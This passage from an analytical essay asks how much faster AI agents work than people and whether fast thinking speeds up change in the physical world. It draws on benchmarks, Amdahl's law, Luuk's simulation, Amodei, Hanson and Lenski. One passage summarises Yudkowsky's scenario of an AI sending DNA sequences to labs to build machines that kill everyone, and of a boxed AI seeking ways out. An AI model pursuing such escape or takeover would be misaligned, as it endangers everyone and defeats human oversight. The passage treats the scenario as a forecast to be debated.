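| Medium | 6.5 | 10 | $3.80 | 56 |
| High | 15.1 | 22 | $9.08 | 62 |
| Extra high | 24.4 | 51 | $14.83 | 62 |
| Maximum | 41.8 | 245 | $26.54 | 65 |

The model gains 11 points on the maximum setting compared with the low one, but takes 7.6 times as long. If a person needed two hours for the average task, the model would be 22 times as fast on the low setting and less than three times as fast on the maximum.

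Failed attempts reduce the advantage further. Suppose an agent (an AI that works on a task by itself) takes 40 minutes, a person needs 15 minutes to check the result, and half of the attempts fail. On average, it takes two attempts, or 110 minutes, to get a good result. A person who could do the job in 100 minutes would finish sooner without the agent.

Failed runs also tend to take longer. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological image analysis, the runs with the worst scores lasted a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for the good ones. This is partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks, but even within a single task, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

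Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents do better when they work for longer. They gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for different lengths of time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The agents did not always work for the requested time, but GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long on the longest request as on the shortest. Its score improved on only 23% of the tasks and did not change on 64%. Extra time sometimes helped a lot. On one computer task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Much of the time spent on long reasoning could therefore be avoided in principle, if somebody can tell in advance which tasks need it.

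### Timing people and AIs on the same work

Few studies time people and AIs on the same tasks, and their results differ widely. The best recent comparison uses *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by collecting receipts, searching emails and bank records, and filling in an old web form, and a new email changes the requirements partway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

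OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement puts Astra at about 40 minutes per task, with a score of 72.6%, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes, with a score of 65.7%. That makes Astra about 2.4 times as fast as a skilled person, and Sol about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is rough because OpenAI simulated the delays and may not have used a median. It also overstates the AIs' speed, because they did not finish all the work. The gap between partly and fully finished work can be large. In the original June tests, the best agent earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

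The office benchmark *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. Its 100 tasks, such as editing documents and building spreadsheets, take people an average of 2.32 hours. All five AI models in the main comparison were faster and cheaper than people, but the best model scored 17.91 and people scored 27.79, so part of the speed came from producing worse work. The comparison did not include the strongest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

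People have been faster than AI agents on short computer tasks. People took a median of 266 seconds on the 153 everyday web tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593 seconds and Qwen 3.5 took 621. In 17% of its runs, Sonnet reached the 30-minute limit without succeeding. In *OSExpert* (2026), human experts averaged 11 to 48 seconds on various computer tasks, and AI agents took about 5 to 50 times as long. Some of the agents kept repeating a difficult step that had already failed.

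One explanation is that clicking through a familiar website requires little thought. A person does it almost automatically, while an agent has to look at the screen, write out some reasoning and choose an action, over and over. On a task of several hours, people also have to read, plan and write, and there the AI's faster reading and writing count for more. But the two tests that people won used models from early 2026, and Astra came out in September. Nobody has published times for Astra on those short tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the type of task and how much from better models. (The time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes do not settle this, since they measure how long a task takes people and not how fast the AI does it.)

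An AI can also reach human level at a task before it can do the task quickly. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the best humans, but only with far more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level in a normal match. The first AGI could likewise be slow if it reached human level only on its slowest and most expensive setting. It would probably get faster later, as chess programs did, but by then the world would have had some time to adjust.

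### When more copies help

These figures are for one system working alone. A company can also run many copies cheaply by batching them, because the chip then fetches the parameters once for all of them. Today's hardware is therefore much better suited to running more copies than to making one copy faster.

The problems in OpenAI's October mathematics release are a good example of work that can be divided among copies of an AI system, because each problem can be started before the others are solved. If each of the 4,000 or so problems took three hours, one copy would need 500 days to get through them, and a thousand copies would need 12 hours.

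Running more copies of an AI system may not make finding a fault in a computer program much faster. Suppose the search takes 60 ten-minute tests, and each result determines what to test next. One copy needs ten hours. A thousand copies could try several guesses at each stage, which would help if the single copy had been guessing badly. But if its guesses were already good, the thousand copies would also need about ten hours, because they would still have to run the tests in sequence.

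Running several copies of an AI system at once can save some of the time lost to failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail and a company starts ten at once, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand, so the company almost always gets a good answer in the time of a single run. This assumes that the failures are independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. The company also needs a quick way to find the good answer. A computer can check ten formal proofs, but somebody may have to read all ten versions of a memo.

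Multiplying the number of AI copies by their speed advantage over people is misleading. A thousand copies that each work ten times as fast as a person can do the work of 10,000 people if the work divides neatly, but they would still need more than a month to finish a chain of reasoning that takes one person a year.

### The speeds in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, a leading AI company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder by March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of a better system that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, so each copy does about a year of human thinking in a week.

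The forecast behind the scenario equates human thought with about ten tokens a second. Thinking 50 times as fast would then mean 500 tokens a second, about nine times GPT-6 Astra's output speed. That is a big step for a frontier model, but it doesn't require a speedup anywhere near the ten-million-fold clock ratio.

To be 50 times as fast as a person on an eight-hour task, an AI would have to finish in just under ten minutes. If Fable 5 still spent 3.1 of those minutes running tools, as in the office example, it would have to write its 139,000 tokens at about 360 a second, roughly four times its measured speed. At its measured speed, it would have to complete the task with about 35,000 tokens.

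## How much of that speed carries over to action in the world?

Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, of which they spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for deliveries, test results and other people's answers. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in 0.9 weeks but still has to wait 10 weeks. It finishes in 10.9 weeks, about nine times as fast as the people.

To get the general rule, let p be the share of the time that people spend thinking, and k the number of times faster that the AI thinks. If the whole project originally took one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/k and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

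speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on all of them at once.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if k = 10 | Speed-up if k = 100 | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
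| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

When thinking is half of a project, an AI that thinks a million times as fast as people finishes only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times as fast. The exact value of k matters only for projects that are almost all thought. In the vaccine example from the first section, design took one day out of 301, so p was about 0.003.

In this formula p is a share of calendar time, not of labour. A biologist who reads papers while her cells grow is working, but her reading does not change how long the project takes. Yudkowsky suggests a rough test of what sets the pace in a field, which is whether its laboratories close at night. If a laboratory closes so that its researchers can sleep, the researchers must be limiting its progress more than the instruments are. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their apparatus. Most laboratories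 do close, so he infers that instruments are not the main limit in most fields. This test probably overestimates p, because cells keep growing after everyone has gone home, and a researcher's day includes hours of pipetting that faster thought would not shorten.

Once thinking is fast, shortening the waits saves more time than speeding up thinking further. In the 100-week project, the AI spends only about 8% of its 10.9 weeks thinking. Doubling its thinking speed again would save 4% of the time, while halving the waits would save 46%. A sensible AI would therefore put most of its effort into shortening the waits, and how far it could do so depends on what causes them.

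### What the AI would be waiting for

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, by asking how much an extra unit of it adds. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit what plentiful intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, data, predictability, human constraints and the laws of physics. To estimate how long a project will take, it helps to group the delays by what would shorten them.

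Delays from physics and biology are the hardest to shorten. Amodei points out that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerator data can decide between, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better with the same data. Intelligence also wouldn't help much with forecasting a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless.

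Machinery and transport cause delays that money and better design can reduce. A commenter quoted in *Contra EY* (Sokolsky, 2022) says that a computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw materials to finished product, even in a factory that already has the right machines. The commenter adds that no factory runs entirely without people, and that even highly automated ones need physical changes before they can make something else. An AI could design a faster production line, but it would have to build it with today's equipment. Making a robot arm move 100 times as fast gives it 10,000 times the kinetic energy, so an AI can't simply run existing machines at the speed of its thoughts.

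People can take minutes or months to reply. An AI that needs a supplier could write to a thousand of them at once and take the first good offer. If a supplier also uses an AI to answer, the reply may come within seconds. Companies have a reason to let an AI answer, since a company that takes a week will lose orders to one that replies immediately. But some replies have to come from a particular person, such as a patient who must consent to an operation.

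Legal and official delays are the least predictable, because a government can abolish a waiting period in a day or keep it for a century. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in about two months instead of nine. However, some of these delays exist to give people time to notice a mistake or to object, so abolishing them removes a safeguard even when it saves time.

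### What fast thinking is worth

Yudkowsky expects more from fast thinking. In the "Returns on Speed" section of his 2013 paper, he describes time as a resource that lets events happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the jet plane built on the earlier engine. He notes that Intel did not double its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its most valuable discoveries could only come after earlier ones.

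Computers can perform an enormous number of steps in a short time. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. A processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 operations in sequence in a single day. He grants that a multiplication is much simpler than a remark, and as the previous section showed, a language model needs a vast number of operations for each word. Still, a fast AI can supply a long chain of reasoning that a large crowd of people cannot.

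He grants that slow instruments and machines might hold a fast AI back. They have improved more slowly than computers, but he points out that nobody has had a strong reason to build faster ones while the speed of human thought has limited the pace of work.

Yudkowsky's way around this problem was protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. If an AI could do that by thought alone, he wrote, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better than any earlier method, and six years later nobody has built a molecular factory. This counts against "very soon", though not conclusively, because Yudkowsky had a superintelligence in mind and none has existed to use the predictions. As Sokolsky notes, AlphaFold 2 also gave only one stable shape per protein,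 although proteins change shape with their surroundings, and it could not handle complexes of several proteins.

Yudkowsky does not expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion, because he expects more from better algorithms. But he thinks a wait that seems short to people could be long for an AI. He compares the AI to a whole civilisation that thinks at high speed but is locked in a box with slow internet access. Its members would plan every message carefully and look for faster ways to affect the world outside.

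He also asks when the events an AI causes will outpace human reactions, which he estimates take weeks or months for governments and seconds or minutes for individuals. This standard is easier to meet than a 100-fold speed-up. The AI in the 100-week project is only nine times as fast as people, but it finishes in 11 weeks, when many parliaments would still be debating the matter.

### A simulation in which thinking takes no time

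Amdahl's law assumes that a fast thinker carries out the same steps as a slow one, but a clever thinker might need fewer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) studied this possibility with a computer simulation. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu.

In the simulation, an agent has to find the useful ideas among 100 that might help and, in the harder scenarios, another 900 that never do. The agent can test some ideas only after it has confirmed others. It tests one idea at a time, and each test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones, however intelligent the agent is.

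Luuk represents intelligence by a number between 0 and 1, called β. With probability β the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the available ideas are useful, the chance that the next pick is useful is

β + (1 − β) × r

When only one idea in 100 is useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a useful one about 90% of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 about 11% of the time. The better agent therefore needs about an eighth as many tests. As useful ideas become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine. When every idea is useful, the advantage disappears because even a random pick succeeds.

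Luuk ran each scenario 100 times for each level of intelligence. These are the average times the agents took to make every gain they could find:

| Scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Very intelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect searcher (β = 1) | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
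| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Intelligence increases speed by nearly the same factor in the digital and physical scenarios, but the perfect searcher needs 9.4 units of time in the digital scenario and 902 in the physical one. Most of the difference comes from the physical scenario's longer tests, although its ideas also affect each other's value more. Even the ordinary agent finishes the digital scenario about ten times as fast as the perfect searcher finishes the physical one.

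The 902 units amount to about nine tests in a row. If each test took a week, the perfect searcher would need nine weeks, and if each took six months, it would need four and a half years. Whether physical research is slow in absolute terms depends on how long the tests take and how many must be done in sequence, so the simulation doesn't show that it is.

In the scenarios with authorisation, ten of the ideas need approval. Testing one of these takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital scenario, and five times as long in the physical one. In the digital scenario, approval makes the very intelligent agent take 4.9 times as long to finish, and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays slow intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms because, as in Amdahl's law, an agent that wastes little time elsewhere spends a larger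 share of its time waiting. In absolute terms, though, the ordinary agent loses more time (about 56 units, against 41), and the intelligent one still finishes in about a third of the time.

The limit of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, so it is not a finding about scientists or AIs. Nobody has measured β for human researchers. If it were 0.01, a perfect searcher could be up to 100 times as fast. The simulation also counts only the time that tests take, so it cannot show what an AI gains by thinking faster.

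Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's "strongest structural commitment". An intelligent agent might invent a quicker test, or one that settles several questions at once. Luuk replies that checking the new method would also take time, but grants that later tests could then become much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. The agents also cannot run tests in parallel. Luuk argues that parallel tests often give researchers more results without shortening the wait for the decisive one.

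### How a fast thinker could shorten the waits

A project that proceeds by trial and error goes through rounds of thinking and testing, so

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + test time)

Suppose people need 40 rounds, each with a week of thinking and a week of testing. The table adds three improvements one at a time.

| | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 weeks | 1 |
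| The AI thinks 100 times as fast | 40.4 weeks | 2 |
| It also needs only 10 rounds | 10.1 weeks | 8 |
| Each test also takes a day instead of a week | 1.5 weeks | 52 |

Faster thought alone only doubles the speed here, but it may help with the other two improvements. During a one-week test, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast gets almost two years of thinking time, which it can use to plan the next test or design a quicker one. The figures of 10 rounds and one day are made up, and how close a real AI could get to them would vary greatly by field.

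Choosing better experiments and running many of them together can reduce the number of rounds needed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a 2026 example in which two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked. At a 20% success rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs together has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, if the results are independent. At a 1% success rate, it would need to test about 440 designs for the same chance. Either batch could be tested in one round, but the larger one would cost 22 times as much to make and test. The success rate also varied by target, from zero for some to as high as 90% for others, and testing a larger batch of the same designs doesn't help when the rate is zero.

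An AI could also replace some tests with simulations. Sokolsky doubts that this would go very far, because calculating exactly what a complicated physical system will do can take an impossible amount of computing. A commenter on his post replies that an AI could stick to designs it can predict well, for instance by combining many simple proteins instead of making one complicated one. Builders do something similar when they use standard beams because they know how much weight each can carry. This restriction may rule out the best design, but a slightly worse one that works the first time could still save years.

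A better product can take less time to test. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from measuring drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need a large trial to distinguish the benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. If one trial needs 2,500 patients, a trial of a drug with five times the effect might need only 100. This is an exception to Luuk's fixed test time, since a smarter designer shortens the test by producing something whose effect is easier to measure. A larger effect wouldn't shorten the test much for a treatment meant to prevent a disease 20 years later.

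A fast AI can also choose goals that it can pursue through short loops. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that returns 1.001 times the original stake every hour. It sounds worse than one that returns 100 times the stake after a year. But if the gains can be reinvested, an hourly factor of 1.001 compounds over the 8,760 hours of a year to

1.001^8760 ≈ 6,300

so the hourly investment is about 63 times better. This arithmetic is one reason why he expects an AI not to wait for new chip factories while it can still improve its own code.

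The result depends on the small gains continuing. At 0.1% an hour it takes 192 days to reach 100 times the stake. If the AI ran out of improvements after 83 days, it would have gained only about 7.4-fold, and the factory would have been the better choice. The size of the gain matters too: at 0.05% an hour, a full year yields only about 80-fold. Yudkowsky accepts that improvements to the code will reach a ceiling at some point. (Code improvements may also need large experiments on scarce computers, which a later section discusses.)

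A fast AI could choose which projects to work on, so the average project is a poor guide to what it could achieve. Suppose that thinking takes up half the time in 95 of 100 possible projects, and 99.9% of the time in the other five. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people would complete the 95 only about twice as fast, but the five about 91 times as fast. Whether this changes the world quickly depends on what the five are. Writing software and trading shares both give quick results, and success at either could pay for a lot of slower work, but profits from trading can't replace the trials that show whether a drug is safe.

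### Whether trial and error has to take decades

Sokolsky thinks even an AGI would need decades to develop new physical technology. He was responding to a later version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories. In this version, the resulting proteins build tiny machines that kill everyone. Sokolsky objects that the AI would have to get all of this right without the trial and error that human inventors need.

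Sokolsky's evidence is how long past inventions took. People can work very fast when they build on an established technology. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. New kinds of technology took much longer. By his count, 27 years passed between the Wright brothers' first efforts and the mass production of aircraft. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 63 years to get from an early working submarine to one that sank a warship. He also argues that an AGI would depend on human hands and supply chains while it developed replacements for them, which he predicts would take at least 30 years.

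These histories show how much time passed, but not how much of it people spent waiting for tests. One commenter objects that nobody was pressing hard for better submarines during much of the 63 years, and that inventors often had to wait for better materials. A fairer estimate would count only the years when people were seriously working on the problem. Another commenter expects an AGI with human cooperation to do research considerably faster than humans, but accepts that it would need a lot of trial and error.

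Amodei's account of biology also suggests that some long delays came from a lack of ideas. Biologists knew in the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He says that promising work often waits for years because other scientists don't support it, and gives mRNA vaccines as an example. That is one of Sokolsky's own cases, and if Amodei is right, much of the 36 years was not spent on experiments. An AI with plenty of attention to spare might have removed that part of the delay.

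Amodei estimates that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible because a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or large budgets. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AIs could work on them at the same time.

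He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if the limit is a minimum waiting time rather than a maximum rate of progress. Suppose every major project needs four rounds of experiments, and each round takes a year. Then no major project is finished in the first year, however many AIs work on it, but thousands might be finished in the fourth.

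Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess by someone who has worked in biology and now runs an AI company. He expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around more of them over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. Sokolsky's 30 years is also a guess, and it assumes that the time past inventions took also applies to a very different kind of inventor. Amodei's argument is more convincing for biology, because he explains which delays would remain and roughly how long they would last. Sokolsky's is stronger for a fully automated supply chain, where thousands of machines have to work together and a single missing part can stop production.

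### Finding an enzyme system and prescribing acne treatment

In 2026 Anthropic used Claude to look for unknown enzymes in DNA databases. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that about 950 copies searched for 21 hours and found a system with repeating DNA sequences like those of CRISPR. One copy would have needed more than two years to do the same work. Like OpenAI's October mathematics problems, this kind of search is easy to divide among copies.

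Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result on 23 September, and in early October nobody yet knew what the system does. If the laboratory experiments needed to find out took six months, the 21-hour search would be less than 0.5% of the project, and making it instantaneous would save less than a day. A few weeks without an answer is not unusually slow, given how long biologists took to find a use for CRISPR. But we can infer very little from the search time alone about how soon the discovery will be useful, if it ever is.

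Even the 21 hours may leave out some of the work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. According to The New York Times, it has also said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If people did steer the agents towards the finding, a fair estimate of the speed-up should include their time.

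Official delays can shrink faster than biological ones, as a prescribing scheme in Utah shows. In October 2026 the state let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

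Patients see the largest change after the first 100. Suppose the AI takes two minutes to decide and the physician takes six hours to approve. The first 100 patients wait just over six hours, and the 101st waits two minutes, though the AI is no faster. The physician still reads every prescription at that point but no longer delays any of them. A rule can therefore stop causing delays well before people stop checking.

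The scheme is small and cautious. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch and says that Utah is not endorsing the technology, and acne creams are among the safer things to prescribe. But the state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, so it may be willing to extend such permissions step by step.

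Biology still limits how quickly anyone can learn from the scheme. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so if patients sign up quickly, the AI could be prescribing without prior approval before anyone knows how the first 100 patients did. That risk is probably acceptable to the state for acne cream. If a drug's side effects took five years to appear, regulators who wanted to see the results first would have to wait five years, however quickly the AI wrote prescriptions.

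## What do past transitions and fast machine systems show?

Life, human brains, farming and industry each spread through a world that was not arranged around them, so their histories are a rough test of how quickly a world out of equilibrium changes. The world was very far from equilibrium each time, yet the changes took anywhere from centuries to billions of years. Much of this variation in speed comes from cycle time, the time a process needs for one round of copying, trying or learning.

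### The first replicator and the first brains

In Yudkowsky's account, little happened for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. A star that burned for longer did not make later stars burn for longer, so nothing built on earlier successes. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that helped to make one another, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few of those copied themselves better than the original and became the ancestors of everything alive today.

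The first living cells had a whole planet of raw material and no competitors, a larger opening than any newcomer has had since. Copying alone could have filled it quickly. If a cell weighing a trillionth of a gram divided once a day, and neither it nor its descendants ran out of food, they would weigh 1.3 trillion tonnes after 100 days, roughly the dry weight of everything alive now. Yet life took more than a billion years to put much oxygen into the air, and about three billion to produce animals.

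The slow part was the search for better designs. Evolution tests a mutation by how many offspring the whole organism leaves, so each test takes at least a generation, and most mutations are useless or harmful. Yudkowsky thinks this search mattered more than the amount of living material. He argues that replacing the first few tons of life with a few dozen modern cells would have moved evolution ahead by billions of years, and the missing tons would soon have grown back.

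Brains made the search faster, because an animal can try out an idea without growing a new body. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have watched evolution but never seen intelligence argue about the first humans. The sceptic supposes that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, but says these creatures can't build anything complicated because they can't control ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The believer thinks brains could be a thousand times as fast. His boldest forecast is that, a billion years from now, they might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. Even that was too slow, since Lockheed's engineers needed only 143 days for the P-80 jet.

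The human takeover was still slow compared with the timescales discussed in the AI debate. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago and has lived by hunting and gathering for more than 90% of the time since. One person could test an idea in an afternoon, but there were few people, and without writing, many ideas were lost when the people who had them died.

Yudkowsky agreed with a reader that the dialogue was a surface analogy, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would be over. He wanted to show how absurd a correct forecast can sound in advance. As another reader pointed out, this shows only that radical change is possible, not that it is probable. Yudkowsky also admits that he chose his analogies carefully, using knowledge that isn't in the analogies themselves. A fair sample would include newcomers that failed.

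A commenter raised a more specific objection, asking what would stop an AI's discoveries from spreading as human inventions do. Chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in human brains, because species rarely exchange genes. But people copy each other's inventions, which has limited how far any inventor can get ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install a better piece of brain. His answer works for improvements to the AI's own mind, but much less well for its products, since anybody can use a new drug or a published proof. Also, unlike chimpanzees, who did not anticipate humans, people have been expecting AGI for decades.

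### How long economic changeovers took

The economist Robin Hanson put numbers on the later transitions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the last two million years. For most of that time the estimates are really population counts, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found three periods of steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, and joined each to the next with the formula

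output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old way of life would have produced, and y is what the new one would have. If a is 1, the result is x + y. The larger a is, the sharper the switch.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous mode | a | Length of changeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
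| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

The last column is derived from Hanson's figures rather than reported by him. It gives the number of years growth takes to go from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the old rate and the new one. That time equals 4.4 divided by the product of a and the difference between the two growth rates.

Hanson calls the farming changeover sharp and the industrial one smooth, but this is true only when each is measured in its own doubling times. Farming took over within three doublings, while industry needs about 68. In calendar years, the industrial changeover is less than a fifth as long as the farming one. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return.

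How fast knowledge spread may have set the pace of both. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He takes this as a weak hint that the industrial mode is essentially a network of specialists exchanging knowledge. If so, it grew fast inside the old economy for generations before it was large enough to affect total output. He also considers a different explanation, that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. A large gap could then go unexploited for thousands of years because the economy was too small.

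Hanson calculates that if a fourth mode followed the same pattern, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another version of the paper puts the doubling time in days. At the longest of these doubling times, a changeover as gradual as the industrial one would take about three years, and one as sharp as the change to farming would take about six weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

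This is an extrapolation from very few transitions, and the industrial part of the fit implies that world output should now be growing by more than 5% a year, while actual growth is about 3%. Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data from before 1900. This fit gave nearly the same industrial doubling time but put the crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. It also implied that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. He concludes that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

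The record may show one long acceleration rather than separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The acceleration ended in the 1970s, and doublings have since taken 20 years or more. The funder Open Philanthropy describes a theory that explains both the acceleration and its end. More people had more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. This feedback loop broke around 1880 because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. On this theory, an AGI could restore the loop, since its owners could spend extra output on more AIs.

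We can't tell from the figures which account is right. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had built an elaborate model of the same record said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument. The rough timescales are safer to rely on. Farming took millennia to transform the world and industry took centuries, even though there was enormous room for change in both cases.

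### Bacteria in a new environment

In a laboratory, researchers can separate the gap from the cycle time by holding the cycle time constant. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put bacteria from a single strain of *E. coli* into 12 flasks containing a little glucose. Every day since then, his team has moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it multiplies 100-fold and uses up the glucose. Growing 100-fold takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. The team also freezes samples so that it can thaw the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. A fitness of 1.5 means that the descendants grow 50% faster than the ancestors in the same flask.

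In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski described the first 50,000 generations with the curve

fitness = (1 + b × t)^a

where t is the number of generations. With b at 0.005 and a at 0.095, which are close to the values they fitted, fitness rises by 36% in the first 5,000 generations. After 50,000 it has risen by 69%, and the last 5,000 of those generations add less than two percentage points. The environment and the daily routine stayed the same, so the slowdown came from the bacteria themselves, which had already made the improvements that helped most.

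This case fits the argument from disequilibrium best. Change was fastest just after the bacteria entered an environment they were not adapted to, and slowed as they became better adapted. But change in the second section's adjustment model almost stops after a few adjustment times, whereas the bacteria were still improving after 50,000 generations, and the fitted curve has no ceiling.

Cycle time still determines how many years this takes. The bacteria went through their first 5,000 generations in about two years. A species that reproduces every 25 years, as people do, would need 125,000 years for the same number.

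The liquid in the flasks has always included citrate, which could feed far more bacteria than the glucose does, but ordinary *E. coli* can't use it when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, or 31,500 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to use it and grew much larger. Experiments with the frozen samples suggest that the ability depended on earlier mutations. Bacteria that started with the ability would have had the citrate to themselves from the first day.

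### Invasions that began slowly

Many plants and animals that people carry to new continents have very little effect at first. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik traced the history of foreign trees and shrubs in Brandenburg, the region around Berlin. On average, 147 years passed between a species' first planting and its first spread into the wild. For trees alone, the average was 170 years.

Any growth by copying starts slowly, which can explain such a lag. If ten trees escape from a park and their number doubles every ten years, a century later there are only about 10,000, scattered over a region. After 150 years there are more than 300,000, and people notice the invasion.

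Other invaders can't fill an existing gap until something they need arrives. Gardeners in Florida planted foreign fig trees for decades without the trees spreading, because each species of fig needs its own species of wasp to pollinate it. Once the right wasps arrived, some of the figs began to seed themselves.

Zebra mussels spread without such a delay. Biologists first found them in the American Great Lakes in 1988, and within about two years they had reached all five lakes. A female can release hundreds of thousands of eggs in a year, and the young drift with the current or travel in ships. The mussels spread quickly because they had a short breeding cycle and could use a transport network that people had already built.

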